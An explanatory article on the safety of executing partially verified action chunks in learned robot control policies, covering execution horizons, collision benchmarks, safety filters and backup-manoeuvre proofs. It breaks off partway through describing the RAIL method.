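# Safety of executing partially verified action chunks in learned robot control

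## What is an action chunk, and why does a robot execute only part of it?

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and readings from the robot's joints into motor commands. Engineers now often train policies on recordings of people steering a robot through a task. From one observation, many of these policies predict a short sequence of future commands, called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, drops the rest, takes a new observation and predicts again. Some systems also run a safety check on the chunk before the motors move. The check may cover the whole chunk or only its beginning, and if the robot continues past the part that was checked, it carries out unchecked commands.

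A single action is a short list of numbers. For the robot arm in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), the list has seven entries: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. The *prediction horizon*, H, is the number of actions in a chunk. The *execution horizon*, h, is the number of actions the designer intends the robot to carry out before a new chunk takes over. When h is smaller than H, engineers call this receding-horizon execution, because the end of the plan keeps moving ahead as the robot carries out the beginning.

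### Where chunks come from

Chunking became popular in robot learning in 2023. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a method for teaching a pair of low-cost arms delicate tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. The researchers used chunking to reduce compounding error, which occurs when a policy that copies demonstrations makes a small mistake, moves the arm to a position rarely seen in the demonstrations, and then makes a worse prediction from there. Their tasks ran to 400–700 control steps, so errors had many chances to compound. A policy that commits to k actions at a time makes k times fewer decisions.

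Chunks also help with pauses in demonstrations. When a demonstrator stops for a moment, the camera image stays the same, so a policy that predicts one step at a time cannot tell from the image when to start moving again and may stay stuck. A chunk that spans the pause also includes the movement that follows it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length by training a separate policy for each length and having the robot execute every chunk to the end. They averaged success over two simulated tasks, each learned once from scripted demonstrations and once from human ones. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, which last two seconds at their hardware's 50 commands per second. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400. They attribute this decline to slow reactions and the difficulty of predicting long sequences.

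In that experiment h equalled H. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made h and H separate settings. Its policy starts from random noise and refines it over several rounds into a chunk, so repeated runs on the same observation can give different chunks. In one test task, a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target and can go round the block on the left or on the right. A policy that draws each action independently may alternate between the two routes and jitter. Committing to a chunk avoids this because the chunk keeps to one route for its whole length. For most tasks, Chi and colleagues predicted 16 actions and executed 8. They compared several execution horizons on some tasks, and 8 was the best for most of those.

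Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions, now use the same interface. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. At each inference step, the model first produces a short text such as "pick up the plate" and then a chunk of actions, usually 50, that fits the text. Most of these systems keep h constant, but *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) and several other recent methods choose h separately for each chunk.

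### How much of the chunk to execute

With H = 16, h = 8 and control steps of 50 milliseconds, the policy uses a camera picture to predict 16 actions, enough for 0.8 seconds of motion. The robot executes actions 1 to 8, which takes 0.4 seconds, then discards actions 9 to 16 and repeats the cycle with a new picture. By the end of action 8, the picture used to predict it is 0.4 seconds old, and an object moving at half a metre per second has travelled 20 centimetres in that time.

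The example assumes that the policy computes its chunk instantly. Real systems have an inference delay, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines as the lag between taking an observation and having its chunk ready. Because of this delay, the robot acts on even older observations.

For those 0.4 seconds the robot is in *open-loop execution*, meaning that no new picture changes the sequence. The controllers inside the motors keep correcting the joints towards their targets. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that safety monitoring may also continue, but a monitor can only help if it can interrupt the sequence.

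Setting h = 1 would give the robot a new image for every action, but it would also make control slower and less smooth. According to *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026), calling a large model at every control step takes too long and makes the motors chatter, while executing the entire chunk lets tracking errors build up uncorrected. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes how successive chunks may follow different strategies, so that a robot with a short execution horizon jerks from one to the other. The same paper gives about half of H as a common choice for h.

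Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, put the trade into a small formula. Suppose every join between chunks costs a fixed loss c, and the drift within a chunk of h executed actions costs k·h·log h, where k is larger for a policy that predicts poorly. A task of L actions has L/h chunks, so the total loss is

$$L\left(\frac{c}{h} + k\log h\right),$$

which is smallest at h = c/k (rounded, and kept between 1 and H). Costly joins favour long execution, poor prediction favours short execution. Wang and colleagues use the formula only to show that a best value exists, and the logarithmic form of the drift is an assumption. Their measurements of π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, do have the shape it predicts, with success first rising and then falling as h grows.

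The effect of executing more of each chunk varies by task. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on 50 simulated two-arm tasks, with 900 episodes per task. (The paper uses H for the number of actions executed, while some other papers use it for chunk length.) Average success was 48.8% when the robot executed 5 of the 50 actions in a chunk, 57.8% at 25 and 53.4% at 50. These averages suggest a single peak, but success on a bell-ringing task had two. It peaked near 6 actions, fell by almost 40 percentage points around 25 and recovered to a second peak near 35. On a task of putting bottles away, success was 0.3% at 5 actions, 79.3% at 25 and 70.8% at 50.

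So frequent new observations can ruin a task outright. An experiment in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) points to a possible reason. π0.5 had to pick cubes from a conveyor belt, and one version of the policy barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. If the robot replanned early, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start again and the arm never got past it. That version did best at h = 15, while a version with less training did best at h = 5. Li and colleagues ran only 15 to 20 real-robot trials per setting and warn against reading much into small differences, but the mechanism is plausible and would explain a figure like 0.3%.

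Training a policy to predict later actions seems to improve the earlier ones, even if the robot discards the later ones. Nie and colleagues retrained π0.5 with different chunk lengths on six tasks and always executed 10 actions. Success was 57.2% for policies trained to predict exactly those 10 actions and 77.9% for policies trained to predict 50. This benefit has a limit when objects are moving, and Li and colleagues found that the best prediction horizon was about one second of motion.

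The tail of a chunk is also the part least connected to the present scene. Wang and colleagues found that in π0.5, all the actions of a chunk draw on the same image features with nearly the same weights. The last action therefore depends on the opening image just as the first does, although that image is out of date by the time the robot reaches the last action.

All of these percentages measure task success, which is a poor guide to safety. Success in LIBERO depends on where the objects end up, so a run can count as a success even if the robot hits something on the way. The h that completes the most tasks may not cause the fewest collisions.

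### Averaging overlapping chunks

ACT handles the joins between chunks in another way, called *temporal ensembling*. The policy predicts a full chunk at every control step, so the chunks overlap. With H = 16, up to 16 chunks contain a prediction for the same moment, and the robot executes a weighted average of those predictions. Zhao and colleagues use the weights $w_i = \exp(-m\,i)$, where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m sets how fast the weights fall.

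The oldest prediction thus counts most. With m = 0.1 and 16 overlapping chunks, it receives about 12% of the total weight and the newest receives less than 3%. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) criticises this choice, arguing that chunked policies are accurate partly because they act as implicit ensembles, and that the exponential weights reduce this benefit by playing down recent predictions. Averaging gave ACT a modest measured gain of 3.3 percentage points, and it worsened the performance of a method that retrieves actions directly from the demonstrations. The technique is still used, for example in *NestDex* (2026), a system for dexterous manipulation.

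Averaging complicates safety checks because the executed action may not appear in any of the chunks. Suppose one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and a later one passes it on the right. A check may correctly approve both, but their average may head straight for the obstacle. A designer using temporal ensembling has to check the averaged action itself, and can do this with certainty only for the next step, because later averages depend on chunks the policy has not yet predicted.

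### The verified length

H and h describe what the policy predicts and what the robot is supposed to execute. Assessing safety also requires the *verified length*, v, which is the number of consecutive actions, starting with the first, that have passed a stated check. If actions 1 to 5 pass and action 6 fails, v is 5, even if actions 7 to 16 would pass on their own, because the robot has to execute action 6 before them.

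When the robot executes h actions, the number it executes without a check is h − v, or zero if v is at least h. With the numbers of the timing example:

| Verified length | Executed without a check |
|---|---|
| v = 0 | actions 1 to 8, or 0.4 seconds of motion |
| v = 5 (below h) | actions 6 to 8, or 0.15 seconds |
| v = 8 (equal to h) | none, if a new chunk takes over on time |
| v = 16 (equal to H) | none, even if the robot runs to the end of the chunk |

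The first row describes ACT as Zhao and colleagues published it. At each step, their algorithm predicts joint targets, averages them and sends them to the motors without a checking stage.

A value of v between zero and h can arise in two ways that call for different responses. The check may have found a violation at action 6, so executing that action would mean doing something the system has already flagged. Or the check may have run out of time after action 5, so it is unknown whether action 6 is safe. In either case, the designer can avoid executing unverified actions by having the robot stop the chunk after action v, provided it has something safe to do at that point.

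Setting v = h avoids checking actions that will be discarded, but it works only if the next chunk arrives and passes its own check before action 8 ends. If no checked chunk is ready and the robot continues to action 9, it executes unchecked actions that the designer never planned for. In general, a robot that runs to action n > v executes n − v unchecked actions, regardless of the planned h.

Checking the whole chunk gives the robot a reserve of 0.4 seconds of checked actions in this example. The checks on these later actions are less reliable than those on the first ones, because checking action 16 requires predicting the scene 0.75 to 0.8 seconds after the last picture. This hardly matters for a fixed table, but it matters a good deal for anything that moves on its own.

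The same chunk can also have a different verified length for each check. Diffusion Policy scales most action values to the range found in its training data and clips every prediction to that range. Chi and colleagues do this for numerical stability, but it also acts as a crude limit on position commands. All 16 actions satisfy that limit by construction, so v = H for that check. Clipping doesn't show that any of the actions avoid collisions, so without a further check, v = 0 for collisions.

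### What "verified" can mean

A claim that a chunk is verified is incomplete unless it specifies which property was checked. Joint limits are the easiest to check, by comparing each commanded angle or speed with the range that the manufacturer allows. A collision check computes where every part of the arm would be and tests for overlap with a map of the surroundings. Where contact is permitted or unavoidable, a check may instead bound the energy that the arm would carry into it, which requires masses and speeds as well as shapes. Some systems also score how likely the chunk is to complete the task. That score is useful for choosing between chunks, but it doesn't measure safety, and a chunk with an excellent score may still drive the arm into a person.

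*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 checkers, which it calls verifiers. A verifier takes a context (observations, a goal, perhaps an instruction) and a candidate, which can be anything from one action chunk to an entire policy, and returns a score. The survey sorts the methods by the source of the judgement and compares them on *availability*, meaning how early and frequent the verdicts are and how few resources they take, and on *credibility*, meaning how much an engineer can infer about the task from a high score. It finds that credibility falls as availability rises across the literature.

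People can judge most directly whether a behaviour is the intended one, but using them takes the most labour. Nobody can approve a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, so human supervisors watch the motion and take over when it looks wrong. Signals that the policy already produces, such as its uncertainty about its actions, take little extra work to use, but they describe the model and relate only indirectly to events in the room. Separately trained neural networks can score many candidates quickly, but the quality of their scores depends on how relevant their training data is to the current scene.

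Strict safety relies mostly on rules and formal methods. Reachability checks compute all the states the robot could reach while following a planned motion and test whether any of them touches an obstacle. Other methods use a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative in the allowed states and comes with a rule that keeps it from falling below zero. Unlike benchmark success rates, such methods can yield proofs. But a proof applies only to the system described in its assumptions. In an example from Wan and colleagues, So and colleagues derived a barrier function whose guarantee holds for an exactly computed quantity. In the experiments, a neural network approximates that quantity, and the guarantee would carry over only with an additional verification step that was left out. The resulting filter may work well in practice, but the evidence for it comes from measurements rather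 than a proof.

Every check relies on a model of the robot, and all but the simplest joint-limit checks also rely on a model of the scene. Even a perfect collision-checking algorithm will accept a motion through a box that is missing from the map. Some methods account for part of this uncertainty. Reachability-based trajectory design, one of the methods in the survey, includes the controller's error in tracking the planned path, but as a result it rejects some safe motions. Another method bounds the error of a learned vision system, but the bound holds only with high probability and only near the system's training data.

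The meaning of an action depends on the model. In ACT, an action is a target position for the joints, recorded from the arms that the human demonstrator holds rather than the arms that do the work. Zhao and colleagues chose this because the gap between the target and the actual position determines how hard the robot presses. To push a battery into its slot, for example, the policy may command a position inside the remote control, which the gripper will never reach. A geometric check that treats the target as the real position would reject this motion as a collision. If an engineer turns the check off for the remote control, it no longer protects against hitting the remote by accident. A better check would need a model of the motor controller and of the contact, and a rule for which contacts the task permits.

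## What goes wrong when a robot executes unchecked actions?

An unchecked action is often harmless. A check would have passed it anyway if the policy predicted it well, the scene has stayed the same and nothing is in the arm's way. Harm becomes likely when small errors carry the arm off course, when something moves, when the policy never learned to avoid an obstacle, when two chunks fit together badly or when a check covers only part of the robot. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another, or may make it worse.

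### Errors that add up between observations

*From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested two VLAs on a WidowX, a small tabletop arm. NORA-LONG predicts five actions at a time, and SpatialVLA predicts four. The tasks were to put a carrot in a pot, put a red bottle and a hamburger in the pot, and put a pink toy at the right corner. At first the robot executed every predicted action before the policy predicted again, and the arm frequently crashed into its surroundings. Sui and colleagues attribute the crashes to overly large movements that accumulated over the chunk. The collisions stopped when they had the robot execute only the first action of each chunk.

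If each action is a displacement that is one centimetre too long, the gripper will be five centimetres off after five actions executed without a new camera image. The joint controllers can't correct this error because they are accurately following the wrong targets. A policy that makes a new prediction after every action can respond to the first centimetre of error before adding a second.

After the change, NORA-LONG succeeded in 80% of trials with the carrot and 70% with the pink toy. With the bottle and the hamburger it failed every time, because the robot placed the first object and then stopped. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is the pause problem that Zhao and colleagues described, where a policy keeps predicting no movement when the scene doesn't change. The arm could probably do the task, since NORA, a sister model pretrained without chunks, succeeded in 40% of trials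 on a nearly identical task with a pan instead of a pot.

Sui and colleagues don't report how many crashes occurred, so the case shows how such crashes can happen but not how often. It also isn't evidence for safety checks, because the verified length was zero both before and after the change. Only the execution horizon was shortened. The robot still executed one unchecked action per prediction, and if that action had pointed at an obstacle, the arm would have hit it.

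Sui and colleagues suspect that chunks work better at higher command rates than their real arms support. In the LIBERO simulation, which runs at 20 actions per second, training NORA to use five-action chunks raised average success from 73.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from the long tasks, where success rose from 45% to 63%. A five-action chunk lasts a quarter of a second in LIBERO, but a full second on a robot that accepts five commands per second. These success rates don't show whether the chunks caused more collisions.

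Frequent replanning does not catch every error. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes how a misunderstood instruction or a flaw in the plan can stay dormant for several steps and cause a failure only at a later contact. Each step looks competent on its own, so a new image may not reveal the mistake.

### A scene that changes after the picture

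Even when a policy's predictions are perfect for the scene in its camera image, the arm can hit something that arrived after the image was taken. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA* that VLAs deliver chunks more slowly than the arm needs commands, so a safety mechanism that checks only whole chunks is slow to respond when an obstacle enters the workspace. They therefore check individual commands.

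A safety filter, a component between policy and robot that can change proposed commands, can become less effective when its information about a hazard's position is out of date. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this in simulation with a filter that keeps the arm out of an ellipsoid drawn around the hazard. When the hazard had moved 25 millimetres away from its ellipsoid, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, measured as the reduction in collisions. At 50 millimetres, it kept only 28%.

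In another experiment, the hazard moved at 5 centimetres per second, and Agarwal varied how often the filter updated the hazard's position. The collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% for intervals of up to one second. It rose to 28.4% at two seconds and 30.0% at four, about the same as with no updates.

So using a position up to a second old did little damage only because the hazard was slow. If the distance travelled is what counts, a hand moving at half a metre per second covers the same 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, or two 50-millisecond control steps. The moving obstacle in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) completes its crossing in 1.5 seconds. The arm can still outpace it at that speed, but a filter has to update the obstacle's position at every step.

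### Constraints missing from the demonstrations

A policy can hit an obstacle that is plainly visible in a current image if it hasn't learned to avoid it. Wilkinson and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 recordings of a Franka FR3 arm putting a banana into a bowl on a table with no obstacles. When they added clutter, the arm finished the task but hit several objects on the way. Replanning more often would not solve this, because the policy would get new images of the same clutter but still not have learned to avoid it.

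*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a similar case with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. A real arm had to move a blue bowl to a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the direct path. The arm knocked the bottle over without a filter, but went around it when a filter was applied to each whole chunk.

### Jumps where two chunks meet

Two chunks can each be free of collisions and still be dangerous when run in sequence. Suppose one chunk ends with the gripper to the left of a glass, and the next begins with a target 10 centimetres away, to the right of the glass. With control steps of 50 milliseconds, the gripper would have to move at two metres per second, straight through the glass, to reach the target in one step. If the motors can't reach that speed, the arm lags behind its targets, and any collision check that assumed the arm would keep up was done on the wrong positions.

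Checking each chunk separately misses this problem, because the movement from the last executed action to the first new one belongs to neither chunk. The check has to start from the position and speed the robot will actually have at the handover between chunks. Shortening the execution horizon, which worked on the WidowX, can make this problem worse because it makes handovers more frequent.

### Parts that the check leaves out

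Many filters for VLAs protect only the gripper, although the wrist and forearm also move through the scene. In Agarwal's simulations with static hazards, collisions occurred in 31.3% of episodes when the filter covered only the gripper, and in 25.2% when it also covered the wrist and forearm. The larger filter still doesn't check the elbow and upper arm, so the verified length for those parts is zero, no matter how many actions pass the gripper check.

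The gap can also be at the gripper. Agarwal ran an earlier filter, OSCBF, which represents the robot as spheres that end short of the open fingertips. The collision rate with OSCBF was 66.9% on the static tasks, compared with 27.0% for Agarwal's own filter, which encloses the whole gripper. The uncovered fingertips probably explain part of the difference, but the two filters differ in other ways, and Agarwal did not tune OSCBF's settings.

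When a robot picks something up, the shape that must be checked for collisions changes. A path that is clear for an empty gripper may not be clear for one holding a long box. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed the held object from their filter's model of the robot, the share of episodes with collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

A filter can also guard the wrong object. This happened with Agarwal's filter in 6 of 624 simulated episodes, when the model that names the hazard chose a wrong phrase. When the filter finds no motion that satisfies all its constraints, it logs the event and executes the policy's original command, which it could not make safe.

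### How often VLAs violate constraints in LIBERO-Safety

Cui and colleagues built LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark of 75 tasks, to measure how common violations are, which single cases can't show. The benchmark has five groups, each with five tasks at each of three difficulty levels, L0 to L2. Four groups test movement: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object in mid-air. In the clutter group, for example, L0 has familiar obstacles that stay still, L1 has moving ones, and L2 has shapes absent from the benchmark's training data. The fifth group involves no movement and tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The two models tested on it refused between 20% and 80% of them, depending on the level.

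In LIBERO-Safety, each movement task has explicit rules, and the simulator checks for contact between the robot and a protected object, contact between two objects that must stay apart, and gripper forces above a limit. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so every successful episode is free of violations.

Cui and colleagues trained each of eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from L0 and L1, which a motion planner generated and people screened. They then tested the models on the movement tasks, running ten trials per task and repeating them with three random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models at L0, L1 and L2.

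| Model | Grasping | Working with a person | Table clutter | Hand in mid-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78.7 / 59.3 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 88.7 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 62.7 / 56.7 | 55.3 / 58.7 / 51.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7 / 51.3 / 19.3 | 74.7 / 85.3 / 73.3 | 55.3 / 48.7 / 52.7 | 50.7 / 54.7 / 50.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0 / 79.3 / 1.3 | 68.0 / 80.0 / 68.7 | 65.3 / 41.3 / 40.0 | 61.3 / 50.7 / 42.7 |
| π0 | 34.7 / 38.0 / 11.3 | 26.0 / 30.0 / 20.7 | 0.7 / 10.7 / 0.7 | 3.3 / 4.7 / 0.7 |

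Some failures are not safety violations. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. In the remaining 39% or so, it neither finished nor collided. In the failed trials, Cui and colleagues found arms that stopped too cautiously, moved back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in awkward postures or grasped a similar-looking wrong object. The planner, which uses exact scene information, succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided, so most episodes had a safe solution.

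The collision rate depends heavily on the policy's training data. Without any training for these tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 80.3%. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, the rates were still 60.3% and 64.0%. With the benchmark's collision-free demonstrations, they were 10.0% and 11.7% on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks. The drop is very large, although the test tasks may not match exactly across these comparisons. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, the rates were higher, at 12.7% and 20.0%.

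These comparisons vary the training data, not the number of actions executed per chunk, so they don't show how many of the collisions came from open-loop execution. They suggest that good demonstrations prevent many collisions, but that a robot relying on demonstrations alone would still hit something in about one in ten episodes on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks.

### Why task success hides the problem

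Because an ordinary success rate ignores collisions along the way, some studies also report *safe success*, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task and never violated a constraint. SafeLIBERO, a set of LIBERO tasks with added obstacles from *VLSA* (2025), makes this possible by recording collisions alongside success. Agarwal ran π0.5 without a filter for 1,600 episodes on its static tasks. The published rates imply the following split:

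| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| Task not completed | 1.5% | 38.5% |

The usual success rate adds up the first row and comes to 60%. Three quarters of those successes included a collision.

Reporting a success rate S and a collision rate C side by side is better, but it still leaves safe success undetermined. All that follows from the two numbers is

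$$\max(0,\,S-C)\;\le\;\text{safe success}\;\le\;\min(S,\,1-C).$$

For these tasks, S = 60.0% and C = 83.4%, so the safe success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 16.6%. Finding the exact rate requires recording whether each episode was both successful and safe.

With moving hazards, Agarwal measured a success rate of 62.9%, a collision rate of 65.6% and a safe success rate of 29.4%. Wilkinson and colleagues tested unfiltered π0.5 on SafeLIBERO with their own stricter test for collisions, and found 49.1% success and 18.3% safe success.

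The definition of a collision affects all of these figures. SafeLIBERO's original rule flags an episode if the hazard moves by more than one millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. When Agarwal counted only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard, the collision rate for moving hazards fell from 65.6% to 53.9%. Most of the flagged disturbances in the static tasks were not trivial, though, with a median displacement of almost 15 centimetres. A single brush and continuous scraping also count the same in an episode rate, so the rate doesn't measure how much of a run was unsafe.

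Agarwal saw the same pattern on a real SO-101, another small arm, which had to place objects while a bottle or box obstructed its path. In 16 episodes without a filter, the arm completed the task 13 times and touched the hazard 11 times, so it did both in at least eight episodes. This was a small laboratory trial in which a person carried the hazard by hand, so it can't provide an accident rate for homes or factories, but it shows that the problem also occurs on real robots.

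Simulators can make the problem worse by letting agents succeed despite collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six navigation agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. When the simulator let an agent slide along whatever it hit, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact. When contact blocked the agent instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so some of the original successes had depended on sliding.

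Collisions sometimes lower task success. *VLSA* shows π0.5 colliding while trying to put a bowl on a cabinet and then failing the task. Wilkinson and colleagues found that their filter raised average success from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly by preventing collisions that would have ended the attempt.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. Benchmarks also define success differently. π0.5 has a success rate of 58% on LIBERO-Safety's easiest clutter tasks and 60% on static SafeLIBERO. All of the LIBERO-Safety successes were free of violations, but only a quarter of the SafeLIBERO successes were free of collisions.

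## Is a collision-free prefix enough?

A robot could still crash even if the system checks every prefix for collisions before executing it. The robot might finish a collision-free prefix moving too fast to stop in the remaining space. A prefix is safe to execute only if the robot also has something safe to do afterwards.

### Braking in front of a wall

A robot is moving straight towards a wall at 1 metre per second. The wall is 0.47 metres away, and the robot can brake at 5 m/s². Each action lasts 50 milliseconds and keeps the speed constant, so it carries the robot 5 centimetres forward. With an execution horizon of 8, the robot covers 0.40 metres before the next chunk starts. A collision check correctly approves all eight actions, because the robot is still 7 centimetres from the wall when the last one ends.

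A robot that moves at speed s and brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of s²/(2b) to stop. Here that is 0.10 metres, but the robot has only 0.07 metres left. Even if it brakes as hard as it can after action 8, it hits the wall at about 0.55 m/s. A new camera image doesn't help at that point, because no chunk can make the robot brake harder than its motors allow. If the robot also has no room to turn aside, it is in an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines this as a state from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows.

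If the robot executes only seven actions, it covers 0.35 metres. Stopping takes it to 0.45 metres, with 2 centimetres to spare. If braking starts one control step late, the robot covers another 5 centimetres at full speed, and only six actions fit. In general, a robot at distance D from a wall can execute n actions of duration Δt and still stop if

$$n\,s\,\Delta t + s\,\delta + \frac{s^2}{2b} < D,$$

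where δ is the delay before braking starts. For the wall at 0.47 metres, the numbers change quickly with speed:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Actions free of collisions | Actions that leave room to stop | Room to stop if braking starts one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.025 m | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 4 | 0 | collision unavoidable |

At 2 m/s, a collision check would approve four actions even though the robot has to start braking immediately. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on motion planning, points out that the region from which a robot can no longer avoid a collision grows with the square of its speed. For robots that stop the moment the command is zero, that region is no larger than the obstacles themselves, so a collision-free prefix is enough. A slow arm comes close to this ideal because, with the same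 brakes, it stops within a millimetre at 0.1 m/s.

Checking the entire chunk for collisions doesn't solve the problem. If a policy with a prediction horizon of 9 moved the robot at 1 m/s, the check would approve the whole chunk, but executing it all would leave the robot 2 centimetres from the wall and still moving at full speed.

### Adding a backup manoeuvre

The remedy is to check a stop together with the prefix. The robot executes a prefix only if both the prefix and a backup manoeuvre starting from its final state are verified. If either check fails or the checks don't finish in time, the robot follows the backup manoeuvre from the previous round. In the wall example, the system has to check seven actions and the 0.2 seconds of braking that would follow them. A separate program computes the braking, which is not part of the policy's chunk.

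This rule prevents collisions however bad the policy is. The proof uses induction over replanning rounds to establish that the robot starts every round with a verified backup manoeuvre that begins in its current state.

In the first round, the robot stands still and clear of all obstacles, so its verified backup is to stay there. Now suppose that the robot has a verified backup at the start of some round. If the new prefix and the new backup both pass their checks, the robot executes the prefix without a collision and arrives where the new backup begins, so it has a verified backup for the next round. If either fails, the robot follows the old backup, which has already passed its check and so causes no collision. From any point along the old backup, the remaining part is also a verified backup, and once the robot is at rest, its backup is to stay at rest. The robot therefore has a verified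 backup at the start of every round and never collides.

Each step of the proof uses an assumption about the robot or the room:

- The robot starts in a safe state. If it is switched on at full speed 7 centimetres from the wall, it has no backup to fall back on.
- The obstacles are known and don't move. Otherwise a backup that passed its check in one round may be blocked in the next.
- The prediction error has a known bound, and the checks allow for it. With 2 centimetres to spare, the seven actions remain acceptable if the robot may be 1 centimetre further forward than predicted, but not if it may be 3 centimetres further.
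- The backup ends at rest, in a position the robot can hold indefinitely. An arm with working brakes can usually do this. A drone can't simply switch off its motors, so its backup would have to end in a hover or a landing.

The checks also have to cover the motion between control steps, because an arm can hit a thin obstacle while moving between two collision-free positions.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a rule of this kind for wheeled robots, using a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. Their robot makes a decision at least every ε seconds and may accelerate at up to A in between. It may choose a new curve only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

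$$\frac{s^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon s\right).$$

If no curve qualifies, the robot brakes along its previous curve, which the program has already shown to be safe. The formula adds the distance needed to stop from the current speed, the distance the robot may travel before its next decision, and the extra braking distance if it speeds up before then.

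With A = 0, the formula agrees with the wall example and allows seven actions. If the robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² between decisions, the formula allows only five. A check on one chunk can often allow more actions than this worst-case rule because it uses the speeds the policy has planned.

The proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers all values of speed, braking power and reaction time at once, which no series of tests could do. Like any proof, it holds only for the robot it describes. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², the proof for 5 m/s² no longer applies.

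### Why the tail can stay unverified

The induction argument concerns only the prefix and the backup. When the prefix ends, the robot starts either a newly accepted prefix or the backup. Either way, it does not execute the tail of the old chunk, so the argument holds whatever the tail contains.

In the wall example, a chunk of 16 actions at constant speed would take the robot 0.80 metres forward, 0.33 metres past the surface of the wall. A system that required the whole chunk to be collision-free would reject it and stop the robot immediately, although the first seven actions are safe to execute. Leaving the later actions out of the check lets the robot do more without weakening the guarantee. It also shortens the prediction that the check relies on, from 0.8 seconds for the full chunk to 0.55 seconds for seven actions and a stop.

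The guarantee ends when the robot starts executing the unverified tail. If the next chunk is late, the robot has to treat the delay as a failed check and start its backup on time. A verified tail helps here only if it brings the robot to rest, in which case it can serve as the backup. A policy that has learned to slow down in front of walls might produce such tails, but the proof doesn't depend on that behavior.

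### A robot at rest can still be hit

The argument is weakest where obstacles move. By the time the robot has executed the prefix, found no acceptable new chunk and begun to brake, a person may have stepped into the space it verified for stopping. To account for this, the check can treat as occupied all the space the person could reach before the robot stops.

Mitsch and colleagues account for moving obstacles with an upper bound V on their speed. For a robot that doesn't accelerate, they increase the required distance by V(ε + s/b), the farthest an obstacle could travel while the robot executes its prefix and brakes. If the wall at 0.47 metres were a person who might approach at half a metre per second, the robot could commit to only three actions instead of seven.

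This extends the proof to the time the robot is moving, but not to the time after it stops. A person who keeps walking can eventually reach any point in the room, including where the robot is standing. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi say that nobody can guarantee that a robot with a limited view will never collide with anything in an unknown environment with moving objects. They aim instead for *passive safety*, which guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

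Passive safety guarantees only that the robot is stationary if a collision happens. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fast-moving cart satisfies it, even if the cart can't avoid the crash. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop. This requires knowing how quickly the obstacles react and how hard they can brake, and it prevents a collision only if they do brake. A cart that moves at 1 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs one metre to stop.

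### RAIL, a backup rule for action chunks

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, gave an early statement of the backup rule for policies that predict chunks. RAIL (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning) runs alongside a trained policy and leaves the policy itself unchanged. It calls the prefix intended for execution the *head plan* and works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a backup planner computes a safe motion from the robot's initial state. The robot begins with the first h actions of this motion and stores the rest as its backup.
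2. While the robot executes its current h actions, RAIL predicts what the robot will observe when they end. The policy uses this predicted observation to produce a new chunk of H actions.
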